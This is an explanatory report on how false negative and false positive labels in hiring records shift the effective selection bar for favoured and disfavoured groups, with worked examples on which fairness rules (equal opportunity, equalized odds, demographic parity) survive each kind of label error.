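# False Negative and False Positive Labels in Hiring Data: Effects on Who Gets Opportunities

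## How a hiring record can be wrong in two directions

Employers, universities and lenders use statistical models to sort applicants. These models learn from earlier applicants' records by looking for patterns that connect what each person submitted to an outcome somebody recorded for them. Computer scientists call this outcome the label. In hiring, the label usually comes from a human judgement, which can be wrong in two directions. A manager may reject a capable person from a group the manager thinks little of, or accept a weak one from a group the manager likes. The data records both mistakes as if they were correct judgements. Researchers who study "label bias" examine how each kind of mistake affects later applicants.

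*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes one such system. A large company wanted software to choose which applicants for its software engineering jobs should get an interview. Its developers gathered four years of past applications, several hundred thousand in all, and turned each résumé into a long list of variables, such as degrees, former employers, skills, and how often a word like "directed" appeared. They coded an application 1 if the company had made the person an offer and 0 if it had not.

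A recruiter at the company read each résumé first, and only some applicants went on to interviews. A strong engineer whose résumé the recruiter rejected is therefore labeled 0, just like someone who failed the interview. A 1 means that a few employees, mostly asking whatever questions they chose, liked the candidate enough that the company made an offer. The company wanted to know who could do the job, and offers were the closest measure it had on file.

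Other firms use other labels, which have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues simulate a firm that learns from callbacks, meaning invitations to interview. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) considers a company that predicts performance reviews from résumés. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), some developers of test-based hiring tools ask the employer to identify current staff it considers good. A performance review seems closer to job performance than a callback does, but it is still a manager's opinion. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) classify job performance as a latent construct, meaning that it can't be observed directly and has to be measured through a proxy.

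General-purpose chatbots have the same problem, even though a firm can use one to screen résumés without training it on any hiring records. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have tested such screeners by their agreement with human raters or with past hires. These tests treat the old judgements as the correct answers.

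### Two errors, two groups

We assume for now that every applicant is either qualified or unqualified. We call the group that the labelling favours the majority group (A) and the group it disfavours the minority group (B), whatever their sizes. A false negative label records a qualified person as unqualified, and a false positive label records an unqualified person as qualified. The flip rate is the probability that the record reverses a person's true label. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes this rate as ρ_B for qualified members of B and ρ_A for unqualified members of A. The table gives the probability of each recorded label for each kind of person.

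| Group and true status | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| B, qualified | 1 − ρ_B | ρ_B (false negative label) |
| B, unqualified | 0 | 1 |
| A, qualified | 1 | 0 |
| A, unqualified | ρ_A (false positive label) | 1 − ρ_A |

The model assumes the zeros, leaving out cases where a manager overrates a member of B or passes over a good member of A, though both can happen. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) call a false negative label "discrimination" and a false positive label "preferential treatment". They concede that the zeros may not hold exactly but think them a reasonable approximation in many settings. That seems reasonable for a workplace where managers clearly favor one group, but less so where different managers favor different groups.

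Researchers have mostly studied three patterns within this scheme. In the first, used by Blum and Stangl (2019) in *Recovering from Biased Data*, only B's positives are flipped, so ρ_A is zero. Their example is a résumé scorer trained on a biased hiring manager's ratings. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses the same pattern and flips anywhere from none to all of the disadvantaged group's positives.

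*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a similar one-sided error in criminal justice. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data show only whom the police arrested again. Fogliato and colleagues assume that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested, while the data on Black defendants are correct. If "no new arrest" is treated as "qualified", this is the A-only pattern, in which some unqualified members of group A are recorded as qualified. They call their simplifying assumptions implausible in practice and adopt them to keep the mathematics readable.

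Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) flip positive and negative labels at the same rate. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study the two errors separately, which makes it easier to see the effects of each.

All of these patterns differ from plain noise. Any large set of records contains errors unrelated to group, as when a recruiter clicks the wrong box or misjudges a good résumé at the end of a long day. Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, follow most of the field in treating noise as independent of the protected trait and bias as running in one direction for each group. If 10% of each group is qualified and noise flips 5% of all labels, both groups end up with 14% recorded as qualified, so noise creates no gap between them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which concerns images and not job applicants, cites earlier evidence that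 noise does little harm to models but that group-linked errors affect them even at modest levels. How much of the error in real hiring is noise is a separate question. Cowgill quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought most human errors of judgement were better viewed as noise than as bias.

### A flip rate is not a count

Setting ρ_A equal to ρ_B usually isn't even-handed, because the share of records with wrong labels also depends on the base rate p, the share of a group that is truly qualified. False negative labels make up ρ_B × p of B's records, and false positive labels make up ρ_A × (1 − p) of A's.

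In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of them qualified. The hiring record wrongly lists 20% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified and 20% of A's unqualified applicants as qualified. That makes 20 errors in B, or 2% of its records, and 180 in A, or 18%. The record therefore shows 80 qualified people in B and 280 in A, instead of 100 in each. Nearly two thirds of the people listed as qualified in A are unqualified, while only about one in 46 of the 920 people listed as unqualified in B is qualified.

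At a base rate of one half, the two counts match. At 90% they swap, with 180 errors in B and 20 in A. Selective hiring tends to have a low base rate, so an experiment that plants both errors "at the same rate" will often plant far more false positives than false negatives. If false positives look more harmful in such a study, part of the explanation may be that there were more of them, nine times as many in the example above. To match the counts in that example, A's flip rate would have to fall to about 2.2%.

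The count isn't automatically the right measure either. The rate is what matters to a qualified member of B, because one in five of B's qualified people is missing from the record, however small a share of the file that is.

### Errors in the record and errors in decisions

The literature also uses "false negative" and "false positive" for errors in decisions. Cowgill uses "false negative" for a candidate who was refused an interview but would have passed it, and "false positive" for one who got the interview and failed. "Wrong rejection" and "wrong selection" are safer names for these errors. A label error is in the training data and concerns someone in the past, whereas a wrong rejection happens to an applicant now.

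A recruiter's wrong rejection this year becomes a false negative label in the data that a model learns from next year. But even a model with perfect labels would reject some good people, because a résumé gives limited information. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) shows that uncertainty alone typically gives groups with lower average outcomes a higher rate of wrong rejections, and groups with higher average outcomes a higher rate of wrong selections. So a high rate of wrong rejections in B is, by itself, weak evidence that B's labels are bad.

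Bad labels also distort counts of wrong decisions. Sariola and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which younger applicants are the favoured group and older applicants the disfavoured group. Each group has 100 people whom employers did not call back. A model selects 30 of these younger applicants and 20 of these older ones, so its false positive rates appear to be 30% and 20%.

Twenty younger applicants got callbacks they should not have had, and 20 older applicants missed callbacks they should have had. The model selected 15 people from each set of 20. Correcting the record changes the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants the model selects among those who should not get callbacks. It rises from 30% to 37.5% (45 out of 120) for younger applicants and falls from 20% to about 6% (5 out of 80) for older applicants. The gap grows from 10 points to 31, although the model's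 decisions stay the same.

### Three fairness rules

Researchers check a model's decisions against fairness rules, three of which are especially common. Two of these three use the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people the model selects, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people it selects. In the made-up set of applicants below, we know who is qualified.

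| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 40 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 30 | 15 |
| Unqualified and selected | 6 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 36% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |

The table meets equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups. It fails equalized odds, which also requires the same false positive rate. The firm could satisfy equalized odds by selecting 8 unqualified members of B instead of 16. The table also fails demographic parity, which requires the same selection rate. The firm could satisfy demographic parity by selecting 21 unqualified members of B, which would bring the total selected from B to 36.

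The rules therefore give different results when base rates differ. US regulators use a loose version of demographic parity, the four-fifths guideline, under which a disfavoured group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the favoured group's. The selections in the table pass, with a ratio of 86%. The version that meets equalized odds selects 23 members of B and fails, with a ratio of 64%.

Demographic parity can be checked without labels, by counting who was selected. Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on knowing who is qualified, which a firm can judge only from its record. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that such rules become meaningless or misleading when the label itself is discriminatory.

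Hiding group membership from the model doesn't help much either, because other features, called proxies, reveal it indirectly. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) left the gender field out of applications to a master's programme. A simple model could still distinguish men from women almost perfectly using a numerical summary of the essays, letters, résumés and transcripts.

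### Whether there is a true label to get wrong

The discussion so far assumes that each applicant has a true status. Liao and Naghizadeh model this status as a hidden state, one or zero. That is a tolerable simplification for some jobs. Cowgill notes that employers in finance, sales and some manual work can accurately measure the output of people they hire. US guidelines on hiring tests, as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes them, accept evidence that scores track an outcome such as sales figures. They also accept evidence that a test measures a trait such as leadership or grit, though grit is much harder to check than a sales figure.

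Castleman and colleagues count one candidate as better than another only if the first has every relevant qualification that the second has, plus some more. Most real pairs of candidates can't be ranked this clearly. One applicant may have the better degree and the other six more years in the trade, and two sensible managers could disagree about them without either making an error.

The true label is also ambiguous. It could mean that the person would do the job well, or that a fair process would have selected them. Sariola and colleagues use the second meaning, which is close to what Zhang, Ying and Miao mean by the decision an applicant deserves. The two meanings can give the same person different labels, because a fair interviewer still turns down some people who would have done well. Under the second meaning, those records contain no error. Performance also depends partly on the hiring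 decision. Guerdan and colleagues point out that opportunities such as a new job change the outcomes that a model tries to predict, so whether someone would do well may not be settled on the day they apply.

Even if a true label exists, nobody can look it up. Employers never see how the people they rejected would have performed, a problem known as selective labels. Asking experts to judge the old files again may only repeat the bias, as Sengamedu and Pham observe, and the files often lack the detail needed for a new judgment. The usual test of a model, checking its predictions on records held back from training, doesn't help because those records contain the same errors.

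A model's behaviour is also an uncertain guide to whether the hiring record is wrong. Amazon's internal hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and most commentators blamed biased hiring data. Isley and colleagues suggest that the tool may instead have lacked job-relevant information that correlates with gender, and used gendered words as a substitute. In their own admissions data, a model trained on scores they treated as correct was still slightly biased against men.

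Admissions officers had marked 1,112 applicants on a scale from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated these marks as the correct scores, while granting that the marks might contain noise or bias. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by amounts they chose, so they knew exactly how much error they had added.

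## How each error moves the bar an applicant must clear

A model trained on hiring records estimates the probability that an applicant would be labeled qualified, which equals the probability that the applicant is qualified if the labels are correct. When the labels are wrong for one group, the two probabilities differ for that group, and an employer who applies one bar to everyone's predictions holds the groups to different standards.

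Suppose the model knows each applicant's group and has enough data to learn the record's pattern exactly. Suppose also that the flip rate within a group does not depend on what an applicant's file contains. Let η be the true probability that an applicant with a given file is qualified, and let t be the bar.

### The effective bar

An applicant from B appears in the record as qualified only if the person is qualified, which has probability η, and the label has not flipped, which has probability 1 − ρ_B. The model therefore learns (1 − ρ_B)η. The applicant clears the bar when (1 − ρ_B)η is at least t, which means

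η ≥ t / (1 − ρ_B).

The right-hand side is B's effective bar, the true probability that a member of B needs in order to get in.

An applicant from A can appear as qualified in two ways. The person may be qualified (probability η), or may be unqualified and have a flipped label (probability ρ_A(1 − η)). The model learns the sum, η + ρ_A(1 − η), and the applicant clears the bar when

η ≥ (t − ρ_A) / (1 − ρ_A).

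Both results are special cases of a formula that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). If true positives flip with probability ρ₊ and true negatives with probability ρ₋, the learned probability is (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋. That paper gives the effective bar for t = 0.5. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), also by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, extends it to any t, giving (t − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). The two flip rates must add up to less than 1, or the labels carry no usable signal. Neither paper works through hiring, so the hiring figures here are this report's own calculations, not findings from data.

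At a flip rate of 20%, the effective bars are as follows.

| Bar the employer sets | Effective bar for B, with false negatives in B | Effective bar for A, with false positives in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

An employer with a bar of 0.5 intends to select anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. False negatives in group B raise the bar for its members to a 62.5% chance of being qualified, while false positives in group A lower the bar for its members to 37.5%.

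### High bars and low bars

False negatives raise B's effective bar above t by tρ/(1 − ρ), and false positives lower A's below t by (1 − t)ρ/(1 − ρ). At equal flip rates, the ratio of the rise to the fall is t to 1 − t, so the two shifts are equal when t is 0.5. When t is 0.8, false negatives move the bar four times as far as false positives do, and the reverse is true when t is 0.2.

A false negative can only happen to a qualified person, so false negatives lower predictions most for applicants who are very likely to be qualified. These are the applicants near a high bar. False positives raise predictions most for weak applicants, because only unqualified people can receive them.

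False negatives can leave a whole group unable to clear the bar. No prediction for B can exceed 1 − ρ_B, so with a 20% flip rate, a bar above 0.8 excludes everyone in the group. Liao and Naghizadeh found a similar exclusion in credit data. They treated the repayment probabilities for white and Black borrowers at each credit score as correct, then scaled down the Black borrowers' probabilities to imitate false negatives. A lender maximising its payoff on the altered data would have excluded all Black borrowers, even at fairly low error rates.

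False positives instead create a floor, because no prediction for A can fall below the flip rate, ρ_A. Once ρ_A reaches the bar, everyone in A gets in. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives a toy example in which 70% of a group's negative labels flip to positive. With a bar of one half, the most accurate model of those labels accepts everyone in the group, including the unqualified members.

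Liao and Naghizadeh show that an employer who gains u₊ from each qualified hire and loses u₋ from each unqualified one does best by hiring applicants whose probability of being qualified is at least u₋/(u₊ + u₋). If a bad hire loses four times what a good one brings in, the bar is 0.8. A training course that gains four times as much from a capable student as it loses on a weak one should have a bar of 0.2. So false negative labels matter most for selective opportunities and false positive labels for lenient ones.

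Here, a "selective" employer is one that requires a high probability that an applicant is qualified, which is different from having few places. If it is hard to tell from résumés who can do the job, even the top 5% of applicants might have only a 30% chance of being qualified. An employer who accepts only that 5% rejects nearly everyone, but its bar is still at 0.3, where false positives cause a larger shift than false negatives do.

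The number of people affected also depends on how many applicants are near the bar. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, a third of them qualified, with weak applicants more common than strong ones (the density of η is 2(1 − η)). At a flip rate of 20%, the employer selects these numbers of applicants.

| Bar | From each group, correct labels | From B, false negatives in B | From A, false positives in A |
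|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 640 | 563 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 141 | 391 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0 | 63 |

B loses the most people, 109, at the middle bar, because few applicants were strong enough to clear the high bar. But the share of people B loses among those who should have got in rises with the bar, from 12% at the low bar to 44% at the middle bar and 100% at the high bar.

This comparison has twice as many false positives as false negatives because two thirds of the applicants are unqualified. Cutting A's flip rate to 10% gives each group about 67 wrong labels. At a bar of 0.2, A then gains 150 places and B loses 77. At 0.5, A gains 59 and B loses 109, and at 0.8, A gains 9 and B loses 40. The pattern holds, but false negatives become the bigger problem at a lower bar.

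### When the number of places is fixed

Many employers rank the applicants and take, say, the top five, instead of applying a bar. The order of the predictions then determines who is chosen.

Within a group, label errors don't change the order in which a model ranks applicants if the flip rates are constant. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that the learned probability then always rises with the true one. They also tested this on datasets without groups. On one set of spam and non-spam emails, they hid 10% of the positive labels in the training data, and the share of positive-negative pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose only from 2.49% to 2.67%.

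The order of applicants from different groups does change, because a different formula applies to each group's predictions. With false negatives in B at a flip rate of ρ = 20%, a member of B with a true probability of η = 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.72, which ties with a member of A whose true probability is 0.72. With false positives in A at the same rate instead, that person ties with a member of A at 0.875. A member of B with η = 0.5 ties with a member of A at 0.40 under false negatives and at 0.375 under false positives. False negatives therefore hurt B's applicants more than false positives do when η is above 1/(2 − ρ), about 0.56 here, and less when η is below it.

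Consider eight applicants for five places.

| Applicant | True probability | Prediction, false negatives in B | Prediction, false positives in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| B1 | 0.92 | 0.736 | 0.92 |
| B2 | 0.88 | 0.704 | 0.88 |
| A2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.872 |
| B3 | 0.78 | 0.624 | 0.78 |
| A3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.792 |
| A4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.768 |
| B4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

With correct labels, the top five are A1, B1, B2, A2 and B3. With false negatives in B, A3 and A4 replace B2 and B3, even though B2 is the third-best of the eight applicants. With false positives in A, only B3 drops out, losing narrowly to A3. The employer can expect 4.37 qualified hires with correct labels, 4.16 with the false negatives and 4.33 with the false positives.

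Suppose the same employer has no limit on places and sets the bar at 0.75. With correct labels, it hires the same five people. With false positives in A, it also hires A3 and A4, and still hires B1, B2 and B3. These errors leave the employer worse off, but B loses no places. With false negatives in B, all three members of B fall below the bar, so the employer hires only A1 and A2.

When places are limited, false positives in A harm B because each undeserved place leaves one fewer for everyone else. The limit also reduces the harm from false negatives in this example, because an employer who has to fill five places keeps going down the list and reaches B1. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds a related difference between ranking candidates and setting a bar in advance. In a simulation of 100 candidates for 10 places, the quality of the whole pool drifted without the employer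 noticing. Ranking captured 96% of the quality that perfect selection would have, however far the pool drifted. A bar set in advance captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because places went unfilled.

Liao and Naghizadeh prove that, with no limit on places and no fairness rule, errors in B's labels do not affect decisions about A. They point out that if B is a small group, the firm then has little incentive to spend money correcting B's records.

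Economists and computer scientists have studied the fixed-places problem without any labels. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a committee that picks a few finalists but divides every minority candidate's potential by a number β greater than 1. False negatives at 20% likewise divide B's probabilities by 1.25. The paper examines when the committee would do better under the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate.

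In the example above, an employer with two places and false negatives in B would pick A1 and A2. The rule would replace A2 with B1, who is better. But requiring a minority candidate can also replace a stronger applicant with a weaker one. For two finalists and a large pool, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the rule raises the finalists' expected quality only if β exceeds a threshold, which depends on the relative size of the minority group and on how much the best candidates stand out. They assume that potential has no upper limit, as with citations or sales, so their thresholds don't apply directly to probabilities.

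### What the formulas assume

The formulas work only if the model is flexible enough to learn the distorted pattern. Logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, usually isn't flexible enough. Menon and colleagues note that its predictions can come arbitrarily close to 1 whatever the flip rate, so it can't represent a ceiling at 0.8. They used a small neural network for this reason.

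A logistic regression that treats group membership as one more feature multiplies the odds of every member of B by the same factor, but the actual distortion is uneven. False negatives at 20% cut the odds of an applicant with η = 0.5 from 1 to 0.67, and those of an applicant with η = 0.9 from 9 to about 2.6. A single factor would probably fall somewhere in between, lowering the odds of average applicants more than the false negatives do and the odds of the best applicants less. The group would still face a higher bar, but its strongest members would no longer hit a ceiling. Arbuzov models a biased human judge in the same way, as someone who shifts everyone in a group by a fixed amount on the log-odds scale.

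The assumption that flips are independent of an applicant's features is harder to defend. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the flip rates vary between applicants. The formula for the learned probability keeps its form, but each kind of applicant now has a separate effective bar. Suppose managers overlook 40% of qualified members of B who went to little-known universities and no other qualified members of B. At a bar of 0.5, members of B from little-known universities need an η of about 0.83, while the rest of B need 0.5. The predictions can also rank members of B in the wrong order. An applicant from a little-known university with η = 0.8 gets a prediction of 0.48, while one from a famous university with η = 0.6 gets 0.6.

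Menon and colleagues also consider errors that concentrate on borderline cases, as human errors seem likely to, and give conditions under which these errors leave the ranking unchanged. If the only errors are false negatives, the conditions allow a flip rate that is constant up to η = 0.5 and then falls as applicants get stronger. That would fit managers who often overlook a good member of B but seldom overlook an outstanding one.

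The claim that false negatives matter most for selective opportunities depends on how managers' bias varies across the range of η, which the algebra can't establish. If the flip rate is 20% up to η = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line to zero at η = 1, a bar of 0.8 gives B an effective bar of about 0.85 instead of 1.0. That shift is half the shift at a bar of 0.5, where B's effective bar is about 0.60. False negatives would then raise B's bar most in the middle of the range. False positives would likewise lower A's bar most in the middle if managers favour members of A who are nearly good enough but not those who are hopeless. At a bar of 0.2, A's effective bar would be about 0.15 instead of zero. But if managers are most biased when filling senior jobs, the original result understates the problem at the top.

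Plain noise, which flips every label with the same probability in both directions, leaves an effective bar of 0.5 when t = 0.5. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even when the flip rate varies between files, but only for a bar of 0.5. With 5% noise, a bar of 0.8 rises to 0.83 for everyone.

The formulas also assume that the employer applies one bar to both groups. An employer could instead set each group's bar at the share of that group recorded as qualified, and select people whose predictions exceed it. If 40% of B is qualified and the flip rate is 20%, B's bar falls to 32%. The flips shrink the predictions by the same factor, so the people who clear the bar are still those with η above 0.4. False positives in A also cancel. Menon and colleagues (2015) prove that this bar minimises the average of the error rates among qualified and unqualified people, and that constant flip rates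 do not change who clears it. However, it is an unusual hiring policy because it sets different standards whenever the groups' base rates differ.

Finally, the model must be able to tell the groups apart. Suppose it can't, half the applicants with any given file belong to B, and members of both groups with the same file are equally likely to be qualified. A 20% false negative rate in B then turns every prediction into 0.9η. At a bar of 0.5, everyone, including members of A, needs an η of at least 0.556. False positives in A lower that requirement to 0.444 for everyone, so applicants in B also benefit from managers' favouritism towards A. Neither error changes the ranking, so if the number of places is fixed, the same applicants are chosen.

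Proxies for group have an intermediate effect. If 90% of the people with a given kind of file belong to B, false negatives raise the bar to 0.61, and if only 10% do, they raise it to 0.51. A member of A whose file resembles a typical B file also faces the higher bar. If the proxies reveal group almost perfectly, as in the admissions data of Isley and colleagues, the result is close to that of a model that sees group directly. In the planted-error experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate falls sharply as more of its positive labels flip, as expected.

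## Which fairness rules withstand which error

An employer that suspects its hiring record is biased can train the model under a fairness rule to try to cancel the bias. But the employer has to check most rules, including equal opportunity, against the same record. Whether a rule helps depends on which error the record contains, false negative or false positive labels.

### False negatives under equal opportunity

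Blum and Stangl study a simple case with two kinds of applicant file, strong and weak. A strong applicant is qualified with probability 1 − η and a weak one with probability η, where η, their noise rate, is below one half. (In the previous section, η was the probability that an applicant is qualified.) The best classifier, the one with the fewest errors on the true labels, therefore selects every strong applicant and no weak ones. Both groups have the same share of strong files and the same η, so their base rates are equal. Group B makes up a share r of the data, and each of its qualified members is recorded as unqualified with probability v.

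If η is 0.2, a strong member of B is recorded as qualified with probability 0.8(1 − v). When v exceeds 0.375, that probability is below one half, and a model that only minimises errors on the recorded labels rejects everyone in B.

Here is an example with 1,000 applicants, a quarter of them from B, half of the files strong, and v = 0.6.

| | Strong, A | Weak, A | Strong, B | Weak, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
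| Applicants | 375 | 375 | 125 | 125 |
| Truly qualified | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded as qualified | 300 | 75 | 40 | 10 |

According to the recorded labels, the model makes 85 errors on B's strong applicants if it selects them and only 40 if it rejects them, so an unconstrained model rejects them.

Equal opportunity changes this because any model's true positive rate in B is the same on the biased record as in reality. The flips relabel a random 60% of B's qualified people as unqualified, so strong files make up 80% of B's qualified members both in truth (100 of 125) and on the record (40 of 50). The best classifier therefore satisfies the rule on the record, while a model that rejects all of B satisfies it only by rejecting all of A too. Rejecting A's strong applicants would add 225 errors among them (from 75 to 300) and avoid only 45 in B, so the model accepts strong applicants in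 both groups.

Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η) > 0.

The first term is the model's gain from selecting A's strong applicants, and the second is its gain or loss from selecting B's, both measured on the record. The inequality simplifies to rv < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)). With η = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.375, which was also the limit on v without the rule. So the rule has the same effect as multiplying the flip rate by B's share of the data.

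At v = 0.6, recovery succeeds when B is 25% of the data, because rv is 0.15. It fails when B is 75%, because rv is 0.45. The model with the fewest recorded errors then rejects everyone in both groups, so under the rule A loses its places and B gains none.

Recovery is therefore easier when group B is small. If B is at most a quarter of the data and η is below one third, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier at any flip rate below 100%. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It also shows that when the noise rate varies from file to file, the same condition guarantees recovery if η is taken as the highest rate and the base rates stay equal.

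Blum and Stangl's other remedy is to count each of B's recorded positives more than once, until B's weighted base rate matches A's. In the example, each would count four times. This works whatever B's share, but it can fail if people are also missing from the record. Suppose a quarter of B is qualified, half of those are mislabeled as unqualified, and two thirds of B's truly unqualified members are missing. A quarter of B's recorded members are still labeled qualified, so reweighting changes nothing.

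### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds also fails on this record. The best classifier selects 20% of the truly unqualified people in each group. But the record lists 200 members of B as unqualified, and the classifier selects the 85 of them who have strong files, so its false positive rate in B appears to be 42.5%. Training under equalized odds excludes the best classifier because it seems to break the rule.

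In the example, if the model may choose at random among people with the same kind of file, the version with the fewest recorded errors instead selects all of B's strong applicants, 92.5% of A's strong applicants and 30% of A's weak ones. Because the record undervalues B, about 28 strong members of A lose their places and about 112 weak members of A gain undeserved ones. This raises A's false positive rate to 42.5%, matching the inflated figure for B.

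Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, but their counterexample concerns missing records rather than wrong labels. Half of the people in each of groups A and B are qualified, but half of B's qualified members are missing from the data. The best classifier then selects half of A but only a third of the people left in B, which violates demographic parity. They say that demographic parity has similar limitations when labels flip, but they don't give a separate example.

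Flipping a label removes nobody from the data, and a selection rate doesn't depend on labels. In the example above, the best classifier selects half of each group before and after the flips, so it satisfies demographic parity. Under demographic parity, as under equal opportunity, a classifier that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, so the comparison of errors and the resulting condition are the same. Sharma and Deshpande's condition for recovery under demographic parity also reduces to this inequality when no records are missing. In this model, demographic parity works as well as equal opportunity if the only fault in the data is false negatives in B.

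All of these results depend on equal base rates. Suppose instead that 40% of A's files are strong and 20% of B's are, with η still at 0.2. The best classifier then has a true positive rate of 73% in A and 50% in B. It breaks equal opportunity even when every label is correct, so training under that rule would exclude it. Blum and Stangl say the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings but defend it for others, such as alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but police arrest them for at very different rates. An employer seldom has comparable evidence, because a lower share of recorded positives in B could come from wrong labels, a real difference in the applicant pool, or both.

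### The mirror case: false positives in A

Blum and Stangl don't cover false positives in A, but the result below follows from their proof if you swap "qualified" with "unqualified" and A with B.

A's unqualified members are now recorded as qualified with probability v. With η = 0.2 and v = 0.6, a weak member of A is recorded as qualified with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so an unconstrained model accepts everyone in A. The errors move a random share of A's unqualified people into the recorded qualified group, which distorts the measured true positive rate but not the false positive rate. Equal opportunity therefore doesn't help, but requiring equal false positive rates does. Under that rule, a model can accept all of A's weak applicants only if it also accepts all of B's, whose labels are correct.

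The condition for recovery is the same inequality, except that r is now A's share of the data. At v = 0.6 and η = 0.2, training under equal false positive rates recovers the best classifier if A is 25% of the data. If A is 75%, the model accepts everyone in both groups.

This makes false positives harder to undo when the favoured group is larger. If 75% of applicants are from A, 25% are from B, and η is 0.2, equal opportunity can undo false negatives in B at any flip rate below 100%, but equal false positive rates can undo false positives in A only at flip rates below 50%. When the favoured group is smaller, false negatives are harder to undo. In both cases, the group with correct labels has to be large enough to outweigh the other group's errors.

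### Which rules still hold on the true labels

Liao and Naghizadeh ask whether a firm that enforces a fairness rule on the biased record also satisfies that rule on the true labels. In their model, applicants with higher scores are more likely to be qualified, and the share of qualified applicants may differ between groups. The firm sets a cutoff score for each group to maximise its expected payoff, calculated from the biased record, subject to the rule.

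Their β is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the type of error. For false negatives in B, β is the share of qualified people whose labels are correct (1 − ρ_B in this report's terms), so a low β means heavy bias. For false positives in A, β is the share of unqualified people whose labels are wrong (ρ_A in this report's terms), so a low β means light bias.

The table gives their results, with equalized odds following from the two rates it combines.

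| Rule enforced on the record | False negatives in B | False positives in A |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Still holds | Still holds |
| Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) | Still holds | Breaks |
| Equal false positive rates | Breaks | Still holds |
| Equalized odds | Breaks | Breaks |

Which fairness rules withstand an error depends on whether the error changes the mix of scores among people recorded as qualified or among people recorded as unqualified. Suppose group B has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified members, and a cutoff selects 60 of the qualified and 20 of the unqualified. If the record mislabels 30% of the qualified members as unqualified, the remaining 70 have the same mix of scores as the original 100, so the cutoff selects 42 of them, which is still 60%. The other 30 tend to score higher than the members who are actually unqualified, and the cutoff selects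 18 of them. The false positive rate on the record therefore rises from 20% to 29%, because the cutoff selects 38 of the 130 people recorded as unqualified.

If the record wrongly labels 30 of group A's 100 unqualified members as qualified, the remaining 70 still have a false positive rate of 20%. The 30 mislabeled members lower the average score of the people recorded as qualified. The cutoff selects 66 of those 130 people, so the true positive rate on the record falls from 60% to 51%. Neither error affects demographic parity, which counts applicants without using their labels.

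When label errors make a fairness rule fail, the failure disadvantages B. False negative labels in B raise its recorded false positive rate, so when the two groups' recorded rates match, B's actual false positive rate is lower than A's. False positive labels in A lower its recorded true positive rate, so matching that rate to B's gives qualified members of A better chances than qualified members of B.

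### A rule can hold while the bar is wrong

A firm can satisfy a fairness rule on the true labels and still select the wrong number of people. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that false negative labels in group B raise the cutoffs for both groups under any of the three single-rate rules. Under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the firm's true payoff falls or stays the same.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, have the same scores and are equally likely to be qualified at each score. The firm wants to select anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, but 20% of B's qualified members are wrongly recorded as unqualified. Without a fairness rule, as the previous section showed, members of B need a 62.5% chance of being qualified and members of A need 50%. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both require a common cutoff here, and the firm sets it where the average recorded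 probability across the two groups is 50%. Everyone then needs a true probability of 55.6%. Both rules are met exactly, but members of either group whose true probability is between 50% and 55.6% are rejected when they should have been selected.

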